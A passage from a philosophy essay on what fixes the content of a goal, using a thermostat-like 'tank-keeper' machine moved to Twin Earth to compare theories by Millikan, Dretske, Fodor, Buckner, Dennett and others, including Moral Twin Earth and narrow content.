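The substance that helped each time was both H2O and a clear, drinkable liquid. A defender of proper functions can insist on the first description, but the history doesn't favour it over the second. Unlike natural selection, people can choose a machine because it supplies H2O specifically, as a chemistry laboratory might. So if the tank-keeper's goal is about H2O in particular, its builders' thoughts must have made it so.

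### Does staying in service count as selection?

A thing's function can change. The panda's "thumb" is a wrist bone that came to serve as a thumb. Millikan holds that a trait selected for one function can later be selected for another. Its function may be indeterminate in between, but she considers this temporary and uninteresting, and thinks selection more often favours the trait for both functions at once. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that a trait's function depends on why selection has recently maintained it, not on why it first spread.

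After ten years on Twin Earth, the tank-keeper's recent history involves only XYZ. However, natural selection maintains a trait by weeding out variants that do worse, and a single machine has no competing variants. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, suggests a looser condition, that a structure must persist for a reason of a kind that gives it a function. Natural selection is one such reason, and feedback that sustains a structure during a single life is another.

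By that standard, keeping a machine in service sometimes counts. Suppose an inspector visits the tank-keeper every year and would scrap it if the tank were low. The machine is then still there because it keeps the tank full of XYZ, and it plausibly has a new function. If instead its owners have forgotten about it and it runs unnoticed in a locked basement, it is still there only because nobody has removed it. Its work on Twin Earth doesn't explain why it is still there, so it keeps the function its builders gave it. The two machines could be alike inside and have worked with XYZ for the same ten years.

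Lalor doesn't think that feedback quickly replaces the content a thinker's thoughts already have. He writes that if someone transported him to Twin Earth, his water-thoughts would still be about H2O, other things being equal.

A system can also gain a new function without gaining a new goal. If a family keeps a terrier because it amuses the children, the terrier still wants to catch rats. The coin detector has no aims apart from its use, so its owners' reasons for using it can fully determine its aims. The more a system has desires of its own, the less its owners can change its goals just by valuing it for something else.

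### Swampman

Donald Davidson provided the standard test for theories that base content on history. In his 1987 thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, behaves just as Davidson would, but it has no ancestors, has learned nothing and has never met anyone. Davidson denied that it has thoughts.

Millikan agrees, because nothing in Swampman has the function of representing anything. Lalor illustrates this with a man who has a heart attack just as lightning creates his duplicate. The duplicate clutches its chest too, but its "heart" isn't malfunctioning, because no history gives that organ the function of pumping. Likewise, if Swampman's states have no functions, they can't misrepresent anything.

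Fodor disagreed. Aydede quotes his claim that Swampman believes that it is Wednesday and that water is wet, because Swampman has the same dispositions as Davidson.

Lalor takes a middle view, on which Swampman has no contentful states at the first instant but acquires them very quickly. Suppose it starts to wave its hand and there happens to be a fly in front of it. It follows the fly with its eyes, and what it sees keeps the movement going. That feedback gives content to the states that produce the movement. Now suppose instead that Swampman flashed from Earth to one Twin Earth after another, each with its own lookalike of a fly. If this happened too fast for it to complete a single act of perception, its states would have no content.

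Defenders of historical theories reply that these are empirical theories, which intuitions about extremely unlikely events can't refute. Millikan quotes Dennett's remark that physicists who found something that attracts iron, although its molecules aren't aligned as a magnet's are, would have more to worry about than what to call it. The reply is fair, but it also applies to intuitions about a planet with rivers of XYZ, which is no more likely than Swampman. Those intuitions did much to make externalism popular.

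If lightning created an exact duplicate of the shipped tank-keeper, then according to a strict historical theory, the shipped machine could have a goal about water while the duplicate had no goal at all.

### When learning stops

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, looked to the individual's own learning. He began with a definition of information. Let *r* be a signal and *k* what the receiver already knows. The signal carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

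P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

On Dretske's account, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the probability of petrol, given the gauge's reading, is 1. Since information in this sense can't be false, he needed something more to explain how beliefs can be.

His explanation was that a belief's content is the information that a state developed to carry during learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects the child's guesses, until some state in the child's brain responds to the information that something is a bird. If an aeroplane later triggers the same state and the child says "bird", the child falsely believes that the aeroplane is a bird, because the state developed to carry information about birds.

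Someone who learned on Earth what water is would therefore be mistaken about every glass of XYZ, unless they started learning again. Dretske allowed, however, that a person may refine a concept over time.

Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of the learning period. Dennett reports him asking whether a whistle blows to end the practice session and begin "playing for keeps". If an aeroplane prompts "bird" during practice, that response may help to shape the concept, but the same response a moment after the whistle is an error. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, adds that people keep improving their skills for decades, so for many concepts practice never ends.

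This objection does not apply to a system whose learning actually stops. One example is a version of the tank-keeper that tunes its own settings during its first month on Earth, after which an engineer locks them. Locking the settings ends the learning period, as the end of training may for a neural network. If the machine's concept became a concept of water during that month, then applying it to XYZ will be an error for as long as the machine runs. Dretske's theory therefore suits a machine with locked settings better than it suits the human learners he had in mind.

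Fodor's other objection still applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pupil who has just learned the concept of a dog, then sees a fox and takes it for one. If the fox had appeared just before the lessons ended, the pupil would have made the same judgement, so perhaps the pupil learned "dog or fox". Similarly, if the tank had held XYZ during the machine's first month, the machine would have tuned itself in the same way. If the content is settled by the teacher having meant "dog" and the engineers having meant "water", it comes from their thoughts and not from the learning.

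Dretske could reply that XYZ was never present during the lessons, so the learner's state was a perfect sign of H2O. Buckner points out that real learners make mistakes even while learning, so the state almost never matches H2O perfectly. If an imperfect match is enough, the state also matches clear liquids, drinkable liquids and much else, so it no longer has one definite content.

The original tank-keeper never learned anything, so for Dretske its states would have only the functions that people assign to them. Those states would have meant something else if those people had wanted the tank-keeper for a different purpose.

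### Laws in place of history

Fodor's own theory gives history no role. Its central idea, asymmetric dependence, is that a mistake depends on the possibility of getting things right. Foxes sometimes make people think "dog", but only because dogs do. If dogs didn't, foxes wouldn't either, whereas dogs would still do so even if nobody ever mistook a fox for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions that are together enough for a mental symbol "X" to mean X:

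1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If anything else causes "X"s, its doing so depends on the law that Xs cause "X"s, and that law doesn't depend on it in return.
3. The dependence holds at a single time.

The third condition rules out cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation doesn't mean food. The theory also allows thoughts about things the thinker has never met, such as unicorns, as long as these things would cause the thoughts if they existed.

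Twin Earth is a harder case for Fodor's theory. In 1750 Oscar can't tell H2O from XYZ, so anything that stopped either one from making him think "water" would also stop the other. Because neither connection is more basic, Aydede concludes that on the theory both twins have thoughts about "H2O or XYZ", which he thinks may be a welcome result.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gets a different result for jade. Under Fodor's conditions, "jade" couldn't mean jadeite alone or nephrite alone before chemists could tell them apart. It couldn't mean the pair either, because the connection with the pair depends on the connection with each mineral, and vice versa. The conditions therefore assign no content, but the thought could still have had content, since Fodor offered them only as sufficient conditions.

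Fodor wanted the twins' thoughts to differ, and Aydede examines several of his replies. One is that the laws of nature rule out XYZ, but Fodor admitted that this wouldn't help with real lookalikes. Another is that a word covers only substances within a person's reach. If the nearest XYZ is too far away to visit in a lifetime, "water" means only H2O, but if XYZ is nearby and the person has never come across it, the word covers both. Aydede asks what would happen if a taboo kept people from crossing the mountains to the XYZ, or if they became able to cross twenty generations later. If this reply applied to machines, the first spaceship to Twin Earth could change the goals of every tank-keeper on Earth.

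Fodor also suggested that people have a policy of applying "water" only to things of the same kind, and so would stop calling one of the liquids "water" if they could tell the two apart. Aydede objects that a theory meant to explain content can't take policies for granted, because policies already have content. He adds that people who had learned to tell the liquids apart would have different dispositions, so their behaviour doesn't show what Oscar's thoughts are about now.

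The tank-keeper has the same dispositions on both planets. If we set aside the reply about reach, Fodor's theory therefore gives no reason to think that the journey changes the tank-keeper's goal. But if the goal depends only on what moves the gauge, then from the start it covered any liquid that lifts the float, including XYZ, rather than just water.

### What a system would correct itself toward

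Some systems predict what they will sense next, compare the prediction with what happens, and adjust when they are wrong. In Buckner's theory of content, a representation is about whatever property this kind of learning would probably lead it to track better in a given environment, if learning changes it at all. Suppose an animal mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck. It expects quacking and feathers, and when these don't appear, it learns to give more weight to quacking in future, without anyone telling it what a duck is.

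The theory allows people to have concepts they can't yet apply correctly. Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and said, "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, but her concept was still of cats because she was almost certain to learn the difference.

Buckner's main evidence comes from a 2016 experiment on ravens that he ran with Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber. Ravens hide food, and they guard it more carefully if another raven is watching. The researchers first trained ravens to look through a peephole and steal food they had seen a person hide. Each raven then hid its own food in three situations. In the first, another raven watched through an open window. In the second, the window was covered, but the raven could hear another bird behind it. In the third, the window was covered, a peephole was open, and a loudspeaker played raven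 sounds. With the peephole open, the ravens could see no other bird but behaved as they did when one was visibly watching. Buckner concludes that they had been responding all along to whether others could see them, and not just to where another bird was looking. Some sceptics remain unconvinced.

Frogs will go on snapping at pellets however often they make the mistake. Buckner holds that they therefore have no forward-looking content, though their states may have simpler kinds. On his view, an agent that can't improve, even with strong evidence of error, has no contents finer than the distinctions it can draw. By this test, the strictly fixed tank-keeper's goal is at most to keep the tank full of something that lifts the float. XYZ lifts the float as well as water does, so the goal survives the move, though even before the move it wasn't the goal the builders had in mind.

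Suppose a tank-keeper can learn and has a chemical sensor it hasn't yet mastered. Practice would make it better at detecting H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Because Buckner defines content relative to an environment, moving the machine from one planet to the other seems to change its goal on arrival, before it has learned anything new. Most externalists expect the change to take time. One way to restore that delay would be to count both planets as a single environment, since the machine has now been in both. Buckner accepts that a concept can change its content, or split in two, when learning takes an unusual course.

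The words "if learning changes it at all" mean that a system can have forward-looking content even if it never revises anything. It is less clear whether they cover a machine whose owners have switched off its learning, because the machine still has the means to correct itself but can't use them.

### Is there a deeper fact?

These theories give different accounts of the strictly fixed tank-keeper after its move:

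| Theory | Its goal on Twin Earth |
|---|---|
| Dennett | About XYZ if someone chose it for that job; no goal at first if it arrived by accident |
| Millikan's proper functions | The old goal, unless it comes under selection for a new job |
| Dretske's learning period | No goal of its own, only the one people assign to it |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | The same as on Earth, but not about water in particular |
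| Buckner's forward-looking content | The same as on Earth, and no finer than what its gauge can detect |

Dennett denies that one of these answers must be right, and he thinks the same about people. He discovered how many philosophers disagreed when he mentioned the coin detector to Fodor, who called it irrelevant because artefacts have only derived meaning. A state has derived meaning if its content comes from other people's thoughts, as an encyclopedia's does, and original meaning if its content doesn't come from anyone else. Fodor thought that human minds have original meaning.

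Dennett imagines a man, Jones, who is taken to a planet where the animals that look like horses are a different species, "schmorses". Jones looks out of a window and sees one. As Dennett tells it, Fodor, Dretske and Burge hold that there is a fact about what Jones believes, however hard to discover. On their view, he either wrongly believes that he is seeing a horse or rightly believes that he is seeing a schmorse. Dennett would apply the same practical rules to Jones as to the coin detector, and where they don't settle what Jones believes, he thinks the question has no answer.

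Dennett argues for this with a story about a robot. You want to see the 25th century, so you have yourself frozen until 2401 and build a robot to carry and protect your capsule. You won't be awake to guide it, so it must find energy, foresee danger, make plans and form alliances with other robots. It will set goals of its own, and another robot may persuade it to give up its mission. Fodor's view implies that the robot only seems to plan and decide, because all its meaning derives from you. But according to the biologist Richard Dawkins, people are survival machines that evolution built to preserve genes. Dennett concludes that if the robot's meaning is derived because its builder had a purpose for it, then human meaning is also derived, from natural selection.

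Dretske gave a different answer about the robot in a letter that Dennett quotes. He wrote that an artefact couldn't have original meaning when it was created but could acquire some by learning. The robot's goals might then become its own over the centuries, while the tank-keeper, which learns nothing, would always depend on the people around it.

One weakness in Dennett's comparison is that an encyclopedia gets its meaning from people who have thoughts, while natural selection, as he himself stresses, has none. Human thoughts could owe their existence to natural selection and still be the first things in their history to mean anything. His more important claim is that where selection supports more than one reading of a state, nothing else can settle which is correct. He applies this even to the franchise holder in Panama, who may be a fool and whose choice itself needs interpreting.

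Dennett accepts Burge's externalism but finds it unsurprising, because it is true even of a coin detector. He thinks Burge is wrong to assume that content is always determinate.

Millikan accepts that content depends on selection and learning, but she doesn't think this makes it indeterminate in general. There can be a fact about what selection favoured even when we lack the evidence to establish it. Content is indeterminate when selection favoured two things at once or a thinker has confused two things, but the indeterminacy is limited to those cases.

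Her position is more convincing as a general account, because there is a fact about which traits spread and why, whether or not anyone can find it out. But some cases fall into the local gaps she describes. Dennett imagines a tribe who use the word "glug" for the explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, a related gas, and they call it "glug" too. Nothing in their past or present dispositions settles whether they have made a mistake, and Dennett thinks there is "nothing to tell". The tank-keeper is in the same position unless its builders, or whoever has since put it to work, had one of the two liquids in mind.

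## What fixes the content of a goal, and which goals depend on the world

Dretske, Fodor and Buckner built their theories of content mainly for states that register how things are, such as the thought that something is a dog. Goals are a different kind of state. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees while having the goal that it be 70. If the room is at 65, the thermostat's reading is wrong and should change to match the room, but the goal isn't wrong, and the room should change to match it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs have a mind-to-world fit and desires a world-to-mind fit (PhilPapers, *Desire and Motivation*).

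The difference matters because the usual cause of a goal isn't the thing the goal is about. Dogs cause thoughts about dogs, but people mostly want water because they lack it, and the tank-keeper opens its valve because the tank isn't full. Theories of desire therefore tend to look at what a desire leads to. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, call the idea that desires are motivational states the main dogma of the field. The chief rival view, that desires are positive evaluations, is hard to apply to the tank-keeper's float gauge and valve.

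### Acting on one's beliefs

The simplest theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) is that wanting something is being disposed to bring it about. By that standard, a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter, so most versions of the theory also mention beliefs. The blog post Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) quotes a formula that Robert Stalnaker gave in 1984. Slightly reworded, it is:

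A wants *p* if and only if A is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring about *p* if A's beliefs were true.

Someone who thinks there is yoghurt in the fridge opens the door. If her beliefs were true, she would end up with yoghurt, so she wants yoghurt, even if her flatmate finished it last night.

David Lewis, who also explained desires by how they work with beliefs to produce action, posed the general problem in 1974. As Chalmers describes it, we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and have to work out from them what he believes, wants and means. Behaviour alone isn't enough, because the same behaviour fits many pairs of beliefs and desires. For example, the tank-keeper's movements are as consistent with wanting XYZ and believing the pipe carries it as with wanting water and believing the pipe carries that.

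Under Stalnaker's formula, what the tank-keeper wants depends on what its beliefs are about. Suppose it believes that opening the valve will let in water. If this belief is about H2O, then opening the valve would fill the tank with H2O if the belief were true, so the machine wants H2O. If the belief has come to be about XYZ, the machine now wants XYZ. We therefore need another theory to determine what the machine's beliefs are about before we can use the formula to work out whether its goal has changed.

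It also faces counterexamples. Dennis Stampe imagines a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and whose nerves then make him serve that way, though he doesn't want to double fault. Graham Oddie imagines a demon who plants a chip in a man's brain, so that he turns on any radio within reach whenever he believes he can. The man seems to have a compulsion but no desire to hear the radio.

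Grant and Phillips-Brown claim, more cautiously, that dispositions are evidence of what would satisfy a desire. Millie knows the only milk in the fridge is spoiled and has no tendency to drink it, which suggests that spoiled milk wouldn't satisfy her. The tank-keeper can't provide this kind of evidence, because nobody can tell it what is in the pipe.

### What makes a desire go away

Success semantics tries to explain the contents of beliefs and desires together. Frank Ramsey suggested the idea in 1927 with the example of a chicken that avoids certain caterpillars. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey proposed that the chicken's behaviour amounts to a belief that they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte developed this into a full theory in 1990 and 1991. Shojaeenejad, in *Success Semantics*, describes it as a theory of broad content, which is another name for wide content.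 It has two main principles:

- A belief's truth condition is whatever would guarantee that the action it causes, together with any desire, fulfils that desire.
- A desire's fulfilment condition is whatever outcome it would bring about, together with the agent's beliefs, if those beliefs were true.

The second principle is close to Stalnaker's formula. The two principles are circular, because one explains truth by fulfilment and the other explains fulfilment by truth, so Whyte needed some basic desires whose content doesn't depend on beliefs.

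Whyte holds that a basic desire is fulfilled by an outcome that both ends the desire and reinforces the behaviour that produced the outcome, making the agent more likely to repeat that behaviour when the desire returns. He added the second condition because a hard punch in the stomach ends hunger, as eating does, but doesn't reinforce the behaviour that led to it. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* gives the similar case of a hungry person who drinks a pint of sour milk, which might well end the hunger but wouldn't encourage anyone to do it again.

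Imitation cherries are a harder problem. Suppose a woman wants real cherries because she thinks they are healthier, but she can't tell them from imitations. If she buys imitations, eating them ends her desire and leads her to return to the same stall next week, yet she hasn't had what she wanted. Whyte replied that what she wants must go on ending the desire and reinforcing the behaviour however much her senses improve. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we can't say what counts as an improvement without assuming what she wants. Learning to tell real cherries from imitations seems relevant and learning to see subatomic particles doesn't, but only because we already know she wants cherries. A keener sense of taste might also change her desire, for instance by making her fussy about acidity.

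XYZ is imitation water for the tank-keeper. The strictly fixed version has no basic desires by Whyte's standard, because nothing can reinforce its behaviour. If the machine can learn, a tank of XYZ will stop the valve and reinforce its behaviour just as a tank of water would. An engineer could improve its senses by adding a chemical sensor, but whether it then rejected XYZ would depend on how the engineer connected the sensor to the valve. Nothing in the original machine determines which connection would be true to its goal.

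One solution is to limit basic desires to inner states, such as the experience of a cherry-like taste. Real and imitation cherries can both produce that experience, so the problem doesn't arise for basic desires, and only a more sophisticated agent can care which it is eating. The tank-keeper's basic desire would then be for a signal from its own gauge, and shipping the machine couldn't affect that desire. This account works well for itches and thirst, but it is strange for a machine that people built to look after a tank.

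### What a desire is for

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau hold that a desire has the function of producing certain results, whether or not it tends to produce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this solves the problem of the tennis player, because his belief about double faults doesn't have the function of causing them. The view also allows a desire to keep failing to produce the results it is for. If a taste for sweet things evolved because it led our ancestors to sugar, it may still be a desire for sugar in someone who drinks only diet cola. Similarly, the tank-keeper still has its old goal on Twin Earth, unless someone puts it to a new use.

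Fred Dretske argued in 1988 that a desire determines what will work as a reward in learning. When an animal wants water, getting water strengthens whatever behaviour produced it. The tank-keeper that tuned its own settings during its first month on Earth kept the ones that tanks of water reinforced, so if an engineer then locks them, its goal is still about water after the move. If it goes on learning, tanks of XYZ will start to reinforce its behaviour, and its goal may come to include XYZ or shift to it entirely.

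As with selection, the history doesn't settle whether the reward was a full tank of water or just a raised float. Timothy Schroeder's version of the theory avoids this problem by letting the machine's own representations determine what it desires. On his view, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive learning from rewards. But this brings back the difficulty with Stalnaker's formula, because what the goal is about again depends on what the machine's other states are about.

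### When recognition changes and the goal does not

If a goal gets its content from its own function, the goal and the system's perception can come to be about different things. For example, a tank-keeper with a camera and a microphone might learn to recognise liquid by its glint and its sound in the pipe, and keep updating what it has learned. Its goal might be in a separate record, which the builders wrote for a laboratory that needed H2O and then locked.

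After ten years on Twin Earth, nearly all the machine's stored information about how to recognise its liquid comes from XYZ. On Evans's account of dominant sources, its recognition is now about XYZ. On the theory of Millikan and Papineau, its locked goal is still about H2O. If both are right, then each time the tank fills, the machine correctly recognises XYZ, closes the valve and wrongly judges that it has fulfilled its goal.

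With a tank full of XYZ, there are four possible combinations:

| Recognition is about | Goal is about | Judgement that the tank is full of this liquid | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | H2O | False | Unfulfilled |
| XYZ | H2O | True | Unfulfilled |
| XYZ | XYZ | True | Fulfilled |
| H2O | XYZ | False | Fulfilled |

In the first row, the machine fails because it is wrong about what is in the tank. In the second, it identifies the contents correctly, and its only mistake is to treat them as its goal. The last row could describe a machine whose new owners bought it to supply XYZ but kept the settings it had learned from water.

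Stalnaker's formula implies that the second row is impossible. If the machine's beliefs are now about XYZ, it does what would produce a tank of XYZ if those beliefs were true, so it wants XYZ. But suppose an American shop manager's head office sends her to London with a written order to keep chicory in stock. After twenty years, she uses "chicory" as the British do. She rereads the order, buys the plant that Americans call endive and ticks the box. She correctly believes that the shelf holds chicory, in her present sense of the word, but she hasn't carried out the order.

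The order is a piece of paper, and the manager may have aims of her own that have changed with her vocabulary. The machine's order is inside its casing and is the only thing that gives it an aim, so the second row seems to describe it fairly. That row is less likely to describe Oscar, because he keeps rethinking his plan for the pond in terms of the liquid he now recognises, and his goal will tend to change with his other thoughts.

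### Goals more and less exposed

Putnam's argument most clearly covers goals about natural kinds, such as water or gold, provided that the thinker, or whoever supplied the goal, cares about the hidden nature of the substance.

Goals about named individuals depend on the world in a different way. If Twin Earth has an exact double of Alvarez, a machine with the goal of keeping Alvarez's tank full fails if it fills the double's tank instead. It would fail even if both planets had the same water, because the double is a different person. Moving a system can therefore easily frustrate such a goal, but changing what the goal is about takes more, such as years of mistaken identity like those that transferred the name "Turnip" to the hermit.

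Other goals concern kinds that people define by convention. Chess pieces can be made of anything, so the different chemistry on Twin Earth would not change a chess computer's goal. Any dependence on the world comes from other people's rules. If the computer stores the rules itself, its goal is the same wherever it plays. But if a beginner wants to castle without quite knowing what castling is, what she wants depends on the rules of the people around her. Her duplicate, in a community where "castling" is a different move, wants to make that move instead.

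Mathematical goals depend least on the world. Numbers don't vary with the environment, so a machine that searches for prime numbers is looking for the same things everywhere. The words used to state these goals can change meaning, though. "Billion" once meant a million million in Britain and now means a thousand million, so a goal stated with that word could depend on whose usage the speaker was following.

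Mathematical desires are also a problem for theories based on action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wanting pi to be a rational number, which no action could bring about. Defenders of those theories may reply that this is only a wish. Mathematical desires raise another problem if, as some philosophers think, a desire's content is just the set of possible worlds that would satisfy it. Wanting pi to be rational and wanting two and two to equal five would then have the same content, because no possible world satisfies either desire.

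### Moral Twin Earth

Suppose engineers give a machine the goal of dividing a town's water fairly. It is harder to say whether moving the machine could change what counts as fair. Some philosophers think that moral words work much as "water" does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), moral naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts, and one group of them takes the discovery that water is H2O as a model. On their view, goodness may be a natural property even though nobody could identify it just by thinking about the word "good".

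Richard Boyd gave the best-known version in 1988. On his account, a word refers to a property, roughly, if people's contact with the property tends to make what they say with the word more nearly true of it over time. He suggested that "good" refers to a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as love, friendship, health and control over one's own life.

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons answered with a thought experiment about a planet called Moral Twin Earth. Its people use "good" and "right" as we do, to decide how to act and to judge one another, and they normally try to do what they call right. Suppose that on Earth these words track whatever produces the most happiness overall, while on Moral Twin Earth they track whatever people could will as a universal law. Boyd's theory then implies that the two planets' words refer to different properties. So if we say it is right to kill one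 innocent person to save many, and they say it isn't, the theory implies that we don't contradict each other, just as Oscar and his twin don't when they seem to disagree about "water". Horgan and Timmons think this would obviously be a real disagreement.

*From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons, 1996) makes the same point with Martians who would settle on a different moral theory from ours after ideal reflection. If humans and Martians met and learned each other's languages, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. The paper also takes an example from Putnam, who described his deep disagreement with Robert Nozick over whether a government may spend money on welfare. Each had thought hard about his position, and it seems unlikely that more thought would have led them to agree. If different standards give moral words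 different referents, the two philosophers were talking about different things.

Many philosophers take the argument to show that what a moral word refers to depends at least partly on its role in guiding action and feeling. On a strong version of this view, any concept with that role must refer to the same property. An engineer could then confirm that a mind still had its goal of fairness by checking that nothing inside it had changed. Externalists reject that test for goals about water. A valve controller probably couldn't have a goal of fairness in this sense, because it has nothing like guilt or resentment and gives no advice. If its memory contains only the rule "equal litres for every household", its goal is equal shares, and the move doesn't change that goal either.

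### One person on two moral planets

Horgan and Timmons compare two communities. Hambly (2024), in *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument*, moves one person between them, as in a slow switch. Simon goes from Earth to a planet where "ought" plays the same part in deliberation, advice and criticism but tracks a different property. Perhaps people there are less concerned with their own long-term interests. After many years, Simon reasons as follows:

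1. James, a neighbour, did what he ought to do.
2. John, whom Simon remembers from Earth, did what he ought to do.
3. So James and John have each done what they ought to do at least once.

If "ought" works like "water", Simon has acquired a second concept without noticing, so the word changes meaning between the two premises and the conclusion doesn't follow. Hambly thinks it highly plausible that Simon makes no such mistake. Unlike Oscar, Simon would notice that the locals apply his word differently. But people on Earth often disagree about what someone ought to do, and they don't usually conclude that they have different concepts.

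Hambly also explains why "ought" might differ from "water". What "water" refers to depends partly on the samples that people had around them. If "ought" worked similarly, the first people to use the word could hardly have been wrong about what they ought to do, just as parents can't be wrong about which baby they have named. Defenders of causal theories won't accept all of this, but the point about the first users is hard to dismiss.

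### Replies on behalf of causal theories

Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, defends Boyd by stressing a condition that critics tend to overlook. For "good" to refer to goodness, people's contact with goodness must let them learn more about it. If the two planets' moral views would converge after further reasoning, free from bias, then "good" very probably refers to the same property on both planets, and the disagreement is real.

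If the people on the two planets wouldn't converge, those on at least one planet must be failing to learn about goodness. Perhaps their word plays a different role, they started with too many false beliefs, or their methods of reasoning are unsuitable. Väyrynen argues that in each case it is no longer clear that the two groups are talking about the same thing.

The first half of this reply is convincing. The second half is less convincing, because Putnam and Nozick seem like they would never have agreed, yet few listeners would have doubted that both were talking about what governments may rightly do. A follower of Boyd can insist that they would have agreed eventually, but Horgan and Timmons call this kind of answer desperate.

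Other critics question the intuition of disagreement or its importance. Copp (2000), in *Milk, honey, and the good life on moral Twin Earth*, argues that the case poses no threat to moral naturalism. Janice Dowell doubts that knowing English enables anyone to judge whether a word in an imaginary language means the same as one of ours. Jorn Sonderholm argued in 2013 that intuitions about the case are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons replied to him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. The surveys about XYZ are a reason to take such doubts seriously, since philosophers were once confident about that case too.

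A different reply accepts the intuition and changes the theory. David Lewis suggested that some properties are better candidates for reference than others because they mark real divisions in nature. Philosophers call this reference magnetism, and they call the favoured properties natural or elite. Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson (2016) illustrate how it could help with a simple theory, on which a word refers to the property with the highest total score for two things: how well it fits the way people use the word, and how elite it is. Some invented scores show how this works:

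| Property | Fit on Earth | Fit on Moral Twin Earth | Eliteness | Total on Earth | Total on Moral Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces the most happiness | 9 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Could be a universal law | 5 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| A third, highly elite property | 7 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 12 |

The third property has the highest total on both planets, although it isn't the best fit with usage on either. The two words therefore refer to the same property, and the people on the two planets really disagree. But if the third property scored only 2 for eliteness, its total would be 9 on each planet, and the words would refer to different properties again.

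It is also unclear what makes a moral property elite. Lewis held that a property is more elite the shorter its definition in terms of fundamental physical properties such as mass and charge. Hambly points out that a definition of "produces the most happiness" in those terms might be infinitely long. François and Laura Schroeter find it incredible that what we ought to do could depend on the length of such a definition. Dunaway and McPherson instead treat relative eliteness as basic, and suggest that we learn which properties are elite from respectable fields of inquiry, possibly including ethics. Their view is more plausible, but it leaves little independent reason to believe that the third property in the table exists.

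Magnetism might help with water too, by favouring H2O over the looser category "H2O or XYZ". But it couldn't favour H2O over XYZ or the reverse, because the two are presumably equally elite, so it would leave open whether a goal about one could become a goal about the other.

Moving between the two planets changes the content of a moral goal only if an unaided causal theory is right and the planets would never converge. Simon's behaviour may change even if the content of his goal doesn't. After twenty years among people who care less about the future, he may stop saving money and advise his children to do the same. If Hambly is right, Simon still aims to do what he ought, as he did when he arrived, but has changed his mind about what that is.

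## Narrow content: what stays the same when the world changes

Simon may behave differently after his move while keeping the same goal. Oscar and Twin Oscar are the reverse case. If externalists are right, they want different liquids, yet both walk to the sink and turn on the tap when they are thirsty. Defenders of narrow content explain this by saying that the twins' desires have the same narrow content, although their wide contents differ. The tank-keeper would then have a goal, of a sort, that is sure to stay the same after the journey, because nothing inside the machine has changed.

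### Why twins act alike

Fodor gave an influential argument for narrow content in 1987. In the outline given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it goes roughly like this:

1. Beliefs and desires cause behaviour because of the contents they have.
2. A thing's power to cause effects depends only on what the thing is like in itself, so exact duplicates have the same causal powers.
3. Exact duplicates can differ in wide content.
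4. So beliefs and desires must also have a narrow content, which duplicates share and which explains what they do.

The second step is the controversial one, but an analogy with strength supports it. An astronaut on the Moon can lift a weight that you can't lift on Earth, but that doesn't make the astronaut stronger than you. To compare your strength fairly, we would have to consider what you could both lift in the same place. Similarly, Oscar gets H2O from his tap and Twin Oscar gets XYZ from his, but each would get the other's liquid at the other's sink.

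Burge replied that we usually identify causal powers relative to a normal environment. A surgeon might replace a heart with a similar organ whose function is to pump waste, yet we could still reasonably count the two as different kinds of organ. In 1991 Fodor conceded that some outside relations do affect causal powers. He argued that being a planet affects them, but that being in a universe where a certain coin landed heads does not, and neither does having a particular wide content. Lynne Rudder Baker objected that his arguments either leave wide content standing or rule out all relational properties, including those that sciences use to classify things. Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, also rejected Fodor's general argument, but thought that psychology would most likely classify mental states by what is inside the thinker. By 1995 Fodor had given up the idea that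 psychology needs narrow content.

Chalmers (2002), in *The Components of Content*, gives a different argument that avoids general claims about causal powers. He varies one kind of content while keeping the other the same, and compares the resulting behaviour. Suppose you want Superman's autograph. If you think Superman is across the road, you will cross. If you think Clark Kent is across the road, you may stay where you are, although he is the same man. Now suppose the film star Cary Grant was a hoax by animators and the press. His fans' thoughts would have been about nobody, but the fans would have behaved in the same way. In both cases, behaviour depends on how the thinker represents the person, not on who the person is.

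One might object that the twins behave differently, because Oscar is looking for water and Twin Oscar is looking for XYZ. Chalmers answers that we can call behaviour a search for water only if we already know that it comes from thoughts about water, so the description doesn't help to explain the behaviour.

Chalmers's argument is convincing about what a thinker will do next. The tank-keeper moves its valve the same way on both planets, so knowing whether its goal concerns H2O or XYZ wouldn't help anyone predict its next movement. But people also ascribe goals in order to say what would count as success, and for that they need to know which liquid the goal is about.

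### A rule instead of a liquid

The shared content is hard to state. A description such as "the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes around here" may not capture it, because words like "liquid" may have wide content too. On a planet whose lakes held very fine sand that looked and flowed like water, people might use "liquid" for the sand.

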